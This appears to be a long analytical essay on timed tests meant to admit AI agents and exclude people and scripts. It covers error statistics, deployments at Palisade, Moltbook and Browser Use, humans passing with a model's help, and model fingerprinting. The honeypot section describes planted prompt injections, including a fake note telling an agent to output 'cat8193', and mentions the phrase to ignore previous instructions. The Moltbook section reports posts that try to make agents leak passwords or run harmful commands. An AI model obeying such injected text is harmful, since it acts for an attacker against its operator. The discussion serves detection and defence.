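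Xu and colleagues require an agent to pass all three rounds. If their agent's true pass rate were 85% per round, the highest rate that the 47 recorded rounds allow, it would pass 61% of sessions under that rule and 84% if four out of five were enough. Five rounds would take longer, about 36 seconds for an agent at the trial's median, and the operator would need five texts per session instead of three.

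### What the theorems require

When the rounds come one at a time, the binomial figures are upper limits on false acceptance if an intruder's chance of passing the next round is never more than 0.3, whatever happened in earlier rounds. They are lower limits on the agents' success if an agent's chance is never below 0.9.

The problem is harder when the verifier sends all the questions together. An intruder might then make its successes coincide, getting all five answers right 30% of the time and all of them wrong otherwise. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, proved that efficient programs can't do this. Their proof covers puzzles that the verifier creates along with the answers, so it can mark them even if the solver can't check its own work. Ordinary CAPTCHAs and reading tests with stored answers are examples. If no efficient program solves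 one such puzzle with probability noticeably above ε, none solves n independent puzzles with probability noticeably above εⁿ.

In the proof by Canetti and colleagues, a program hides one real puzzle among others that it generated and has the answers to. It gives the whole set to the supposed solver, and repeats this with newly generated puzzles around the real one until the solver gets all the generated ones in a set right. It then takes the solver's answer to the real puzzle as correct. Canetti and colleagues also constructed puzzles that even the verifier can't mark efficiently, and for these, solving many can be no harder than solving one.

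Their theorem covers only rules that require every answer to be right. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2008), in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, extended the result to pass marks. They proved that whenever legitimate users do better than attackers on a single challenge, enough independent challenges and a pass mark between the two rates will widen the gap. If an attacker fails a single puzzle with probability at least δ (here an attacker's failure rate, not the completeness error), then the probability of making fewer than (1 − γ)δk mistakes on k puzzles is at most about

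(100/γδ) · e^(−γ²δk/40).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the pass mark is above the attacker's average. The formula shows that the error eventually falls exponentially, but it is little use for a short test. An attacker who passes 30% of rounds has δ = 0.7, and a rule that allows fewer than 40% mistakes gives γ = 0.43. The bound then takes about 2,700 rounds to drop below 5%. Impagliazzo and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weak for real CAPTCHAs. Jutla, in *Almost Optimal Bounds for Direct Product Threshold Theorem*, calls the factor of 1/40 "debilitating" and replaces it with one close to 1/2, which reduces the 2,700 rounds to about 90.

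*General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (Holenstein and Schoenebeck, 2010) closed the remaining gap by proving that the binomial figure is the right limit, apart from a small added term, for any rule under which an extra correct answer never turns a pass into a fail. For a rule that requires at least four correct answers out of five, the binomial figure is the 3.1% in the table.

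But these theorems don't directly cover a test with a deadline of a few seconds. They assume that a single puzzle is hard even for a solver with much more computing power than the one attacking the whole set. Holenstein and Schoenebeck's construction turns a solver that beats the five-round limit by one percentage point into a solver for one puzzle, but the resulting circuit can be more than 20,000 times as large. Nobody could run a similar construction with a human solver within 15 seconds. For a timed test, it is safer to send the rounds one at a time and rely on the simpler argument.

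Separate clocks also prevent a person from gaining time by skipping a text. If the verifier sent five texts together with a shared limit of 75 seconds and required four correct answers, a person could skip the hardest text and spend almost 19 seconds on each of the others instead of 15. Nineteen seconds is close to the time that the enzyme question might take.

### When rounds are not independent

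These results require errors to be independent, but Xu and colleagues link their texts, so an agent that misunderstands the first may also get the second wrong. This makes no difference under their present rule, which ends the session at the first mistake. If agents had to get four out of five right, one misunderstanding could cause two mistakes, one more than the rule allows. An operator could avoid this by treating each chain of linked texts as one challenge and setting several unrelated chains, but this would make the test much longer.

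Success rates also vary among people and among agents. Suppose the 30% success rate is an average, and a quarter of the intruders pass 90% of rounds while the rest pass 10%. Requiring four passes out of five then admits 23% of all intruders, compared with 3.1% if each had a 30% success rate. An applicant's chance of passing the repeated test depends on their own success rate, so skilled intruders get through almost as often as agents. The largest group of consistently successful intruders is likely to be people who use a model.

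An operator should measure how the pass rate varies between applicants, as well as the average. Testing 300 people once each and testing 30 people ten times each both give 300 attempts, but only the second shows whether a few people pass repeatedly.

### Retries

Most services would let an agent try again after a failure, since a busy server can delay any agent. But each retry also gives an intruder another chance. If a session admits an intruder with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Under the four-out-of-five rule, an intruder's chance grows from 3.1% with one attempt to 9% with three, 27% with ten, and over half with 23.

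Retries also use rounds inefficiently. Three attempts at a three-out-of-three test take up to nine rounds and admit 98% of agents and 7.9% of intruders. A single session of nine rounds with a pass mark of six admits 99.2% of agents and only 2.5% of intruders. An operator that expects agents to fail some rounds should set a pass mark that allows for those failures instead of offering retries.

NIST, the US standards agency, requires services that check passwords to limit failed attempts. These services can count failures by account, but a timed test that needs no registration has no accounts. The verifier could count failures by network address, but agents from different operators may share an address in a data centre, and a determined person can change hers. A small fee or a growing delay for each attempt would work better against someone who needs dozens of attempts, and an honest agent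 would rarely need more than one.

### Base rates

The share of admitted applicants who are agents depends on who applies as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose the test admits 90% of agents and 3% of intruders. If 800 of 1,000 applicants are agents, it admits 720 agents and 6 intruders, so 99% of those admitted are agents. If only 50 of the 1,000 are agents, it admits 45 agents and about 29 intruders, so the share falls to 61%.

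| Agents among applicants | Agents among those admitted |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 1% | 23% |

When 90% of agents and 3% of humans pass, a pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is an agent by 0.90/0.03 = 30. Odds of 4 to 1 become 120 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 30 to 19. If 5% of applicants are agents, the operator would have to cut false acceptance from 3% to about 0.25% for 95% of those admitted to be agents.

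If every rejected applicant can retry twice, nearly all the agents get in, but so do almost 9% of the intruders. If agents make up 5% of applicants, retries reduce their share of those admitted from 61% to 38%.

An operator can estimate the base rate from the overall share of first attempts that pass. With the same error rates, an overall pass rate of 7.35% implies that (0.0735 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 5% of applicants are agents. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of both error rates, and at low base rates it is very sensitive to false acceptance. If the false acceptance rate were actually 5% instead of 3%, the same pass rate would mean that fewer than 3% of applicants were agents. The mix of applicants can also change quickly, for instance if a prank or a cash reward draws people to an agent-only site.

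### Weighing the costs

Base rates and error rates determine the best deadline once the operator has put a price on each kind of mistake. If π is the share of agents among applicants, the expected cost per applicant is

π × δ × (cost of refusing an agent) + (1 − π) × ε × (cost of admitting an intruder).

The next table applies this to 1,000 applicants, using the typical agents and the people from the invented example at the start. It assumes a single round in which everyone who answers in time is right, and counts each refused agent as a loss of 1.

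| Applicants and cost of admitting a person | τ = 10 s | τ = 15 s | τ = 20 s | τ = 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 agents, 200 people; cost 10 | 191 | 57 | **42** | 167 |
| 800 agents, 200 people; cost 100 | 194 | **107** | 294 | 1,658 |
| 50 agents, 950 people; cost 10 | **14** | 30 | 134 | 787 |

The least harmful deadline, in bold, drops from 20 seconds to 15 when admitting a person becomes ten times as harmful. It drops to 10 seconds when most applicants are people. Two services using the same test could therefore reasonably choose different deadlines, and a company that runs the test for many services should let each one set its own τ.

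The two errors also differ in how easily the operator can undo them. An agent rejected because of a brief network delay loses a few seconds and can try again. An agent that is always too slow loses access, and the operator may never find out. A social network that admits a person by mistake may be able to remove her later, but a marketplace may not remove her before she has collected a payment.

If one kind of error could do serious harm, an operator may prefer to cap its rate and accept whatever rate results for the other. US guidance on fingerprint and face recognition takes this approach. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that a revision tightened the required false match rate, the rate at which a system takes one person for another, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Showing directly that a timed test meets the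 stricter limit would take about 30,000 independent human attempts with no passes. A smaller trial could measure the human pass rate for one round and use the number of rounds to calculate the rate for the whole test, but only if people who pass one round are no more likely than others to pass the next.

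## Timed tests in use: a decoy server, Moltbook and Browser Use

Palisade Research and Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, had both used timed tests before Xu and colleagues published their proposal in March 2026. Browser Use introduced one a month later. They tested for different reasons and set very different deadlines: 1.7 seconds at Palisade and five minutes at Moltbook.

### A decoy server for hackers

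Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous uses of AI, ran a deliberately vulnerable server as a honeypot from October 2024 to January 2025 to find out whether hackers had started to use AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe how they sorted the intruders into ordinary bots, agents and people.

The decoy server was available at ten internet addresses in several countries and was listed on search engines that hackers use to find targets. Some addresses had names that looked sensitive, including one that resembled the name of a government defence site.

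To separate agents from scripts, Reworr and Volkov planted instructions in the login message, the output of common commands and some files. The login message was written as an important note from "Sam" to the language model, with an instruction to return the command "cat8193" before continuing with its task. Another instruction was to return the same command followed by the name of the first US president. Such text has no effect on a script that runs a fixed list of commands, but a model may follow it. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

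A person can follow the instructions too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Before the launch, they had tested their own agents, which ran on GPT-4o and typically replied within 1.7 seconds. People needed several seconds to read the text and type a reply. The time limit did not rule out scripts, since most of the bots that attacked the server also responded in under 1.7 seconds. The study therefore relied on the same two assumptions about scripts and people as Xu and colleagues' test.

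In about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential agents, or roughly one per million attempts. Scripts that obeyed an instruction by accident once in a million attempts would produce about as many detections as the study found. A script seems unlikely to give the president's name by accident, but it could more easily follow the login message by accident, because copying one word was enough.

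Reworr and Volkov describe two of the detected sessions, and in both the intruder obeyed the planted instruction. In the first, the median response time was 1.7 seconds, the same as in the earlier tests. In the second, the gaps between commands often exceeded 10 seconds, so Reworr and Volkov thought the intruder was probably a person who had followed the instruction, although they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

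A rough calculation supports their guess. The note from "Sam" has 33 words, which an average adult reads in about eight seconds, and typing "cat8193" takes nearly two more. A person would therefore need about 10 seconds to respond.

But many agents are now just as slow. In Vero and colleagues' honeypot study, two of the five main models typically took about 10 seconds or more to reply. All five were slower than 1.7 seconds, so that limit would have classed them as people. GPT-4o answered without a long chain of reasoning, but many newer models reason before they answer. A deadline based on one model can therefore be too short for later models, even more capable ones.

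Reworr and Volkov could have classified the slow session more easily by comparing each gap with the length of the text before it, since longer texts slow people far more than models. A person who pastes each page into a chatbot would be harder to recognise, because copying takes about the same time for short and long texts.

The study probably also missed some agents, because it could detect only those that obeyed. In the preliminary tests, the crude order to ignore all previous instructions worked less often than a message presented as an important note. Requests for the agent's own instructions also succeeded less often. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, and an agent that resisted it here would have looked like an ordinary bot. An entrance test doesn't have this problem, because an agent trying to get in has a reason to cooperate.

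### Moltbook without a check

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 with no way to check whether an agent had written a post. Xu and colleagues describe it as lacking such a check, which fits this early period. Wired reporter Reece Rogers posted there by copying the web commands meant for agents. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that other people also appeared to be posing as AI.

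Scripts could get in just as easily. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he could register a million agents in minutes.

*When Agents Talk* (Cheong, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, documents how this let accounts flood the site with repetitive messages. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator posted 4,999 such messages in a single minute. They posted 7,179 messages that day, about 3% of all the posts the study collected over 17 days.

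### Arithmetic in scrambled text

In early February, Moltbook began to require that a puzzle be solved before a new post or comment became visible. The puzzle is a short arithmetic problem, usually about lobsters, written with erratic capitals and stray symbols. An invented example is "A lO^bStEr hAs tWeN/tY sHe]LlS aNd lO-sEs fI^vE", and the answer is 15.00.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and gave them instructions that include the rules for its puzzles. An agent had five minutes to answer a puzzle, and its post stayed invisible if it answered wrongly or ran out of time. Moltbook would suspend the agent's account if it failed 10 times.

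The five-minute limit is 20 times as long as the one in Xu and colleagues' trial, and far too long to keep people out. Scrambled spelling slows readers down, but someone reading a 20-word puzzle at a tenth of normal speed would still finish in 50 seconds. Critics have pointed out that people can read the puzzle easily, and Cheong and colleagues note that a person can solve it by hand. The main obstacle for a person is the technical step of submitting the answer through the interface that agents use. Rogers had already used that interface before the puzzle existed.

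Agents can still miss the deadline, mostly because they overlook the puzzle rather than because they solve it too slowly. Wilson and colleagues' agents woke every 20 minutes, did their tasks and stopped. If an agent posted and overlooked the puzzle in Moltbook's response, the puzzle would expire 15 minutes before the agent woke again. The researchers therefore told their agents to check for a puzzle after every post and solve it immediately.

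They also explained how to read the scrambled text, which suggests they didn't expect every agent to manage without help. Critics have complained that small models fail the puzzles. An agent's owner can find these failures hard to notice, because the agent's own records may show a post that nobody else can see. Wilson and colleagues warn that this could have inflated the activity counts in their session logs.

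Scripts can solve many of the puzzles too. One rule-based solver succeeds about 70% of the time, according to its developers. This is plausible because each puzzle combines two numbers with one of four operations, and only the wording and scrambling change. Some simple bots also seem to get through, since bots from a website called ChillSpace were still posting on Moltbook in July 2026.

Moltbook suspends an account after 10 failures, but Wilson and colleagues don't make clear whether the failures must be consecutive. The table shows how many puzzles an account with a 70% success rate could attempt, on average, before suspension under each interpretation.

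| Puzzles answered correctly | Suspended after 10 failures in total | Suspended after 10 failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 puzzles | 42 puzzles |
| 70% | 33 puzzles | 240,000 puzzles |
| 95% | 200 puzzles | Practically never |
| 99% | 1,000 puzzles | Practically never |

If the site counts total failures, a script with a 70% success rate gets about 23 posts onto the site before it loses its account. Even a good agent could lose its account under this rule. Wilson and colleagues' agents ran about 400 sessions each in a week. At that rate, with one puzzle per session, an agent that was right 95% of the time would lose its account about halfway through the week. If the failures have to come in a row, neither the agent nor the script is likely to lose its account.

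A limit on recent failures would separate scripts from agents better. Suppose Moltbook suspended any account that failed eight or more of its last 50 puzzles. Over one batch of 50, this rule would suspend 99% of scripts that are right 70% of the time and only 0.3% of agents that are right 95% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent, which may not be true for an agent that consistently misreads one kind of scrambling.

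Suspensions also matter only if accounts are hard to replace. At 23 visible posts per account, repeating the flood of 4,999 posts would take about 215 accounts. That would have been no obstacle in January, when Nagli could register a million accounts.

There is little evidence on how much difference the puzzle made. Cheong and colleagues have data from the days before and after it was introduced but don't compare the two periods. They conclude that a few people can get around the verification and reach other agents on a large scale, but both floods they document happened before the puzzle was introduced.

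Keeping people out would not have made the site safe. Cheong and colleagues classified 3,378 posts, about 1.5% of the total, as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or make other agents run harmful commands. They point out that such posts are dangerous whether they come from a person or an agent.

### Verification after Meta's purchase

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and emphasised identity in its public statements. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* quotes a spokesperson who praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. The Hacker News user 3rodents posted a quotation in which Meta's Vishal Shah described a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". 3rodents had looked for the technology behind this and found only a login through the social network X.

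Within a week of the purchase, Meta cancelled every agent's API key, the secret code that identifies an agent to the site. To get a new key, an agent's owner had to accept new terms and pass human verification, according to an X post quoted in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026). The terms require users to be at least 13 and make them fully responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported.

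Unlike a reverse CAPTCHA, this verification connects an agent to a person who can answer for it, which could help against someone who registers thousands of accounts. It doesn't show whether the agent or its owner wrote a particular post.

Meta kept the puzzle at first. Wilson and colleagues used agent software from April 2026, and their agents still had to solve the arithmetic before their posts became visible. So at that point Moltbook checked both the owner and each post. An owner could pass both checks without an agent by verifying an account, taking its key and solving the puzzles by hand.

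The check on owners also left most accounts unverified. By 6 June, Moltbook listed 206,839 human-verified agents among 2,895,874 registered ones, or about 7%. The site allows one agent per person and uses X accounts to enforce this limit. Wilson and colleagues mention online reports of agents creating other agents that could pass this check, which would defeat the limit.

### Browser Use's sign-up puzzle

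The company Browser Use wanted agents to open free accounts by themselves. In April 2026 it offered an API key to any agent that solved a scrambled maths problem before a deadline. Luka Secilmis, the engineer who posted it on Hacker News as lukasec, confirmed the time limit but didn't say how long it was.

The puzzles varied more than Moltbook's. The verifier picked a type of problem, a set of numbers and a language at random, wrote the numbers in that language and scrambled the whole text. lukasec's main example used Toki Pona, an invented language with very few words, in which "luka" means five.

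In that problem, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles an hour. A bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles an hour until they meet. One could add up the bird's ever shorter trips as an infinite series, but there is an easier way. The trains meet after 100/118 of an hour, and the bird flies the whole time, so it covers

116 × 100/118 ≈ 98.31 miles.

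Most people would find the language harder than the mathematics. A Hacker News user who was given a problem with Chinese numerals translated it and worked out the price of two discounted items. He misread some of the numbers at first, and his agent pointed out the mistake. Another user said that to perhaps 100 million people or more, such a puzzle would look like a slightly jumbled maths problem. The difficulty for a person therefore depended heavily on which language the verifier used.

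An applicant could also influence that choice. The same user had let his agent solve one puzzle with Chinese numerals, then told it to keep requesting new puzzles until they came up again. A script whose rules covered only one type of problem in 20 could do the same, and would need 20 requests on average to get a puzzle it could solve. To prevent this, a verifier has to limit the number of requests or count each abandoned puzzle as a failure.

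Some Hacker News users objected that a person could ask a model for the answer. lukasec replied that a human using an agent was fine for the company's purposes. The main aim was to admit everyone's agents without human involvement and to stop scripts from collecting API keys in bulk. People could already sign up on the ordinary web page, and owners were welcome to use keys their agents had obtained.

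Admitting a person by mistake therefore did Browser Use almost no harm. A strict deadline would have had little benefit and would have turned away slow agents, which the company regarded as potential customers. Browser Use's staff described the aim inconsistently, though. In the same discussion, lukasec's colleague gregpr07 wrote that the company wanted neither scripts nor humans.

gregpr07 also compared the puzzle to a proof of computation, meaning that an applicant has to spend some computing power to get a key. One user then asked what would prevent the author of a simple script from calling a language model a thousand times. The puzzle itself doesn't prevent it. It only makes each key cost as much as the model's answer, so it discourages bulk collection only if a free key is worth less than that. gregpr07 had argued that the cost of the tokens was too small to bother an agent's owner,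 but a cost that low may not bother someone farming keys either.

By August 2026, Browser Use had retired the puzzle. The notice on lukasec's post gives no reason and tells most users to create an API key themselves and hand it to their agent, which brings back the human step the experiment was meant to remove. Agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can instead use x402, a protocol for paying for web services automatically. A high enough price can make collecting keys in bulk unprofitable, and the company no longer has to work out whether an applicant is a person, a script or an agent.

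## People who use a model to pass

The most obvious way for a person to beat a timed reading test is to give the text and the question to a language model and return its answer. A person aided this way doesn't need to read fast, and anyone with a chatbot can try it.

Xu and colleagues reply that a person who takes part in any step slows the process so much that the answer arrives too late. If the model handles every step by itself, they argue, an AI agent really has passed. They therefore list a person with a model among the attackers that their soundness theorem excludes. But in the same list they concede that no test of this kind can exclude a person whose tools let her meet all the requirements in time.

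### Adding up the handover

An aided human skips the reading, which takes up most of an unaided person's time. She copies the text, switches to a chat window, pastes it in, and brings the answer back. If H is the time these steps take and M is the time the model takes, she meets the deadline when

H + M ≤ τ.

If a person uses a model as fast as the agent in the published trial, which took a median of 7.1 seconds per round, she has 7.9 of the 15 seconds left for the handover. Xu and colleagues don't estimate the handover time, H, but if it is 6 seconds, she finishes in 13.1 seconds and passes. Three such rounds take about 39 seconds, well within the 120-second limit for a session.

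A person who uses a model could run out of time typing a long answer, but she can paste it instead. She also needs a tool to send the web requests, but she can set it up before she asks for a session, when she isn't being timed.

Longer texts hardly affect a person who uses a model, because copying 1,124 tokens takes the same few keystrokes as copying 352. The verifier therefore loses its main way of making the test harder for people.

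The verifier can still shorten the deadline. At 10 seconds, the person in this example would be 3.1 seconds late, but the verifier would also refuse more agents. The table extends the invented example from the time-budget discussion, in which typical agents have a median of 7 seconds. It adds two groups of aided humans who need 6 seconds for the handover. One group uses a model as fast as the typical agents, and the other uses a model with a median of 3.3 seconds, the fastest of the five main models in the honeypot study.

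| Time budget τ | Typical agents in time | Unaided humans in time | Aided humans in time, 7 s model | Aided humans in time, 3.3 s model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 76% | 0.02% | 13% | 65% |
| 15 s | 94% | 0.3% | 69% | 98% |
| 20 s | 98% | 1.4% | 92% | 99.8% |

A 15-second deadline stops almost all unaided humans but few of those who use a model. Cutting it to 10 seconds stops most people who use the slower model, but most who use the faster one still pass. The shorter deadline also raises the share of typical agents refused from 6% to 24%.

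A person who uses a model to pass can choose the fastest one that answers such questions well, while an agent's operator has to choose one that suits the agent's regular work. If the handover takes her H seconds and the model takes M seconds to answer, any deadline short enough to keep her out also keeps out every agent that takes longer than H + M. With a 6-second handover and a 3.3-second model, that limit is 9.3 seconds. Two of the five models in the honeypot study had median times above it.

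Faster models won't necessarily keep out people who use a model to pass, because they save those people time too. Faster models help the verifier only if even the slowest agents the test is meant to admit can answer in less time than a person needs to copy the test into a model and paste the answer back. If all of those agents answered within 5 seconds, a 5-second deadline would exclude anyone who needed 6 seconds for copying and pasting, whatever model they used. But that person could then write a short program to do the copying and pasting.

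Adding rounds doesn't help either, since a person using a model has the same model in every round. At 15 seconds, the person with the faster model answers in time more often than the typical agent. If their answers are equally accurate, extra rounds with a pass mark would refuse agents more often than people using that model.

### Distance bounding and the willing accomplice

Contactless cards have a similar problem. A door reader unlocks the door when a valid card is close. In a relay attack, one attacker stands at the door and another stands near the card's owner. They pass messages between the reader and the card. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the card's replies are genuine.

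Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, proposed a defence in which the card reader sends a series of quick challenges and times each response. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and no signal is faster, so the response time puts an upper limit on the card's distance. The time limit has to be very short. One standard for contactless cards lets a card extend its response time to almost five seconds, which is enough to relay messages over thousands of kilometres.

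Timing exposes a relay attack on a card because a nearby card responds almost instantly and always takes about the same time. Agents' response times vary by several seconds, roughly as much as a person adds by passing messages between the test and a model, so a late answer is much weaker evidence of a relay.

A time limit also fails if the card's owner helps the attacker. The owner can keep the secret key and give an accomplice at the door what he needs for one session. The accomplice is close to the reader, so his responses arrive in time. Cryptographers call this terrorist fraud, after the example of a traveller whose helper supplies the answers to a border officer's questions. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) says that Brands and Chaum left this as an open problem, and extends their protocol to deal with it.

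Defences against this kind of help usually rely on the helper having a secret key. Helping someone through one session reveals enough for that person to work out the key, and the designers assume that owners want to keep their keys to themselves. A language model that answers a reading question for someone has no key to reveal, so a timed test can't use this defence.

### What a pass proves

The second reply, that an agent did pass, fits the formal definition. It even covers the 6-second handover, because the person and the model together count as an agent if they meet the deadline. On this reading, accepting a human who passes with a model's help is never a false acceptance, and the first reply is unnecessary.

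When a person uses a model to pass, the result proves only that a capable model answered some questions about a text. It doesn't show who chooses the words or goals of later messages. The person could write every later message herself, or she could have an agent write them and tell it what to argue for. An agent that picks its own topics under a general instruction from its owner would also pass. The test can't distinguish these cases because they differ in autonomy, and it measures only capability.

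For some services, capability is enough. Browser Use was happy to admit people who used an agent, and a customer who pays for finished work may not care who decided how to do it.

A timed test is not enough for a forum that promises its readers posts chosen and written by AI, or for researchers who want to know how agents behave among themselves. It also does not stop a person who poses as an agent to mislead other agents, since she can have a model answer the entrance questions and then write the false information herself.

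A service could set a deadline for each reply in the conversation itself. If the limit were 15 seconds, people could not type long replies by hand, because an average typist manages only 13 words in that time. They could still tell an agent in advance what to say. The rule would also make little sense on a forum like Moltbook, where agents may wake only every few hours and many posts don't reply to anyone.

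### Signed requests

Some systems verify who is responsible for an agent. Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol in which an agent signs its web requests with a private key and the website checks each signature with the matching public key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds rules for shopping that let a merchant recognise a registered agent, link it to a customer and control how it pays.

Like other credentials, a signature can't show whether a person, a script or an agent used the key. Xu and colleagues make a similar complaint about Google's reCAPTCHA, which now treats traffic as coming from agents if it carries such a signature or is declared as agent traffic. reCAPTCHA then estimates the agent's purpose, for example whether it is shopping for one person or is part of a ticket scalper's fleet.

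How much a signature proves depends on who controls the key. If a company runs agents on its own servers and never gives customers the key, its signature is good evidence that its software sent the request. A customer could still dictate what the agent writes. Unlike a timed test, a signature works for slow agents and identifies the operator, so a service knows whom to contact or block if an agent causes trouble.

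### Posting rhythm

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure agents' autonomy from when they post. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at set intervals, typically of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person can prompt it at any time.

Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours give about 0.03, while intervals of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours give more than 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

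The study covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

The 15.3% is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule doesn't have to post every time. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation is

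√(1 − p).

An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group, even if nobody prompts it. It has to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous.

Moltbook's outage in early February, which Li puts at 44 hours, could push an agent's score above 1.0, though skipped posts alone can't. An agent whose posts were exactly four hours apart 20 times and 44 hours apart once, because of the outage, would score over 1.4, so Li's thresholds would class it as human-influenced. In the first version of the study, dated five days earlier, Li computes the intervals from all of an account's posts and mentions no correction for the outage. In the later version, when Li looked at shorter periods after the site came back, between 39 and 48% of accounts were autonomous.

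The method can also err in the other direction. A person who schedules an agent to post her own words every four hours gets a very low score, and so does a simple script on a timer. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate the rhythm by scheduling their prompts.

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run, so the study relies on indirect checks. The first version found that accounts that posted irregularly more often had owners with no followers on X and content that looked human-directed. The later version, which used more data and a higher minimum number of posts, found no significant link between posting rhythm and either measure.

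That leaves the outage as the main check. Every agent needed new credentials afterwards, and Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents run by people returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents resuming before people did. The 36.9% also seems to come from the paper's first version, since Li classes 54.8% of accounts as irregular in the later version.

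The study's best-known conclusion is that people were behind most of the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as those announcing a lobster-themed religion. Li traced six such themes to the first account that posted about each. Of the four accounts with enough posts to classify, three were irregular, one was in the middle group and none was autonomous. This is weak evidence by itself, because if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

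Posting rhythm could still help a service decide which accounts to look at more closely. It can't serve as an entrance test, because it needs at least five posts, often spread over days.

### Identifying the model from its answers

A service can also try to identify the model an applicant uses, but asking the model is unreliable. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked each of 25 models ten times what it was, and only 8% of the answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer was "gpt-4o-mini" every time.

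Their own method uses multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. Asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. The service puts each question to every known model about 50 times in advance and records how often the model picks each option. It adds one to every count so that no option has a probability of zero. When an applicant answers, the service multiplies the probabilities of the applicant's choices under each model and names the model with the highest product.

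Suppose one model picked blue in all 50 trials and another never did. With seven colours to choose from, the estimated probabilities of blue are 51/57 and 1/57. A single answer of "blue" therefore favours the first model by 51 to 1. A second answer that separates them equally well raises this to 2,601 to 1.

With ten questions, the method identified the right model among the 25 in 99.0% of trials. Yan and colleagues also tested seven models in four kinds of agent software, where accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after 30. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1% after ten answers. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

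Models missing from the service's records are harder to identify. In a test with 20 known and five unknown models, one setting used 30 questions and recognised unknown models as unknown 89.9% of the time and named known models correctly 94.7% of the time. Yan and colleagues tested only models, so it isn't clear how the method would classify a person who picked the colours herself. A person who passed the questions on to a model would probably look like that model.

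Yan and colleagues present the method as a risk to agents, because a hostile website could identify the model and choose an attack that works on it. A service that used the method to screen applicants would also identify the model, and some operators may reasonably object.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) identified models in a setting closer to the Palisade decoy server. They built decoy services that promised passwords and keys to attacking agents. To get them, an agent had to state which model it ran on. Two of the services also required it to write texts such as a risk assessment. Using stated names and writing style together, the researchers identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs across 15 models. Using writing style alone, they identified it in 36 to 54%, compared with about 7% for guessing.

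The declared names were right far more often here than in Yan and colleagues' test, partly because the decoys rejected well-known false names and let the agent try again. The agents may also have been able to look up their model's name in their own settings, which a model questioned directly can't do.

Declared names are easy to fake. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of declarations fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying models by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. This suggests that comparing an applicant's later messages with the style of the model that passed the test could help check who wrote them. But the classifier always picks the closest known model, even for a person's writing, so it would need samples of human writing before it could flag text written by a person.

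The same study also identified the software around the model, which is the most promising way to tell an agent from a person copying and pasting. Some agent programs shorten passwords before the model reads them, each in its own way. Programs also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once. Pasquini and colleagues used these differences to name the right program out of four in 92% of runs. A person who copies questions into a chat window would leave few of these traces, but some agents also leave few, since two of the four programs don't shorten passwords. One check holds a request open for 150 seconds, which is longer than a whole session of Xu and colleagues' test.

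The table applies each kind of evidence to two people. One pastes the entrance questions into a chatbot and then writes her own posts. The other has an agent that passes without her help, and she tells it what to post when she likes.

| Evidence | What it proves | Person who writes her own posts | Person who directs an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed test | A capable model answered in time | Admitted if the handover is quick | Admitted |
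| Signed request | Someone with the registered key sent it | Accepted if she has a key | Accepted if the agent has a key |
| Posting rhythm | The posts were regular or irregular | Probably irregular, unless she schedules them | Probably irregular, unless she schedules them |
| Choices in multiple-choice questions | Which known model the answers resemble | Names the chatbot | Names the agent's model |
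| Behaviour of the agent software | Which program handled the requests | May find no agent program | Names the program |

Posting rhythm is the only hint about the second person, and it is easy to disguise. The direct evidence would be a record of the instructions the agent received, which its operator has and the verifier normally doesn't.
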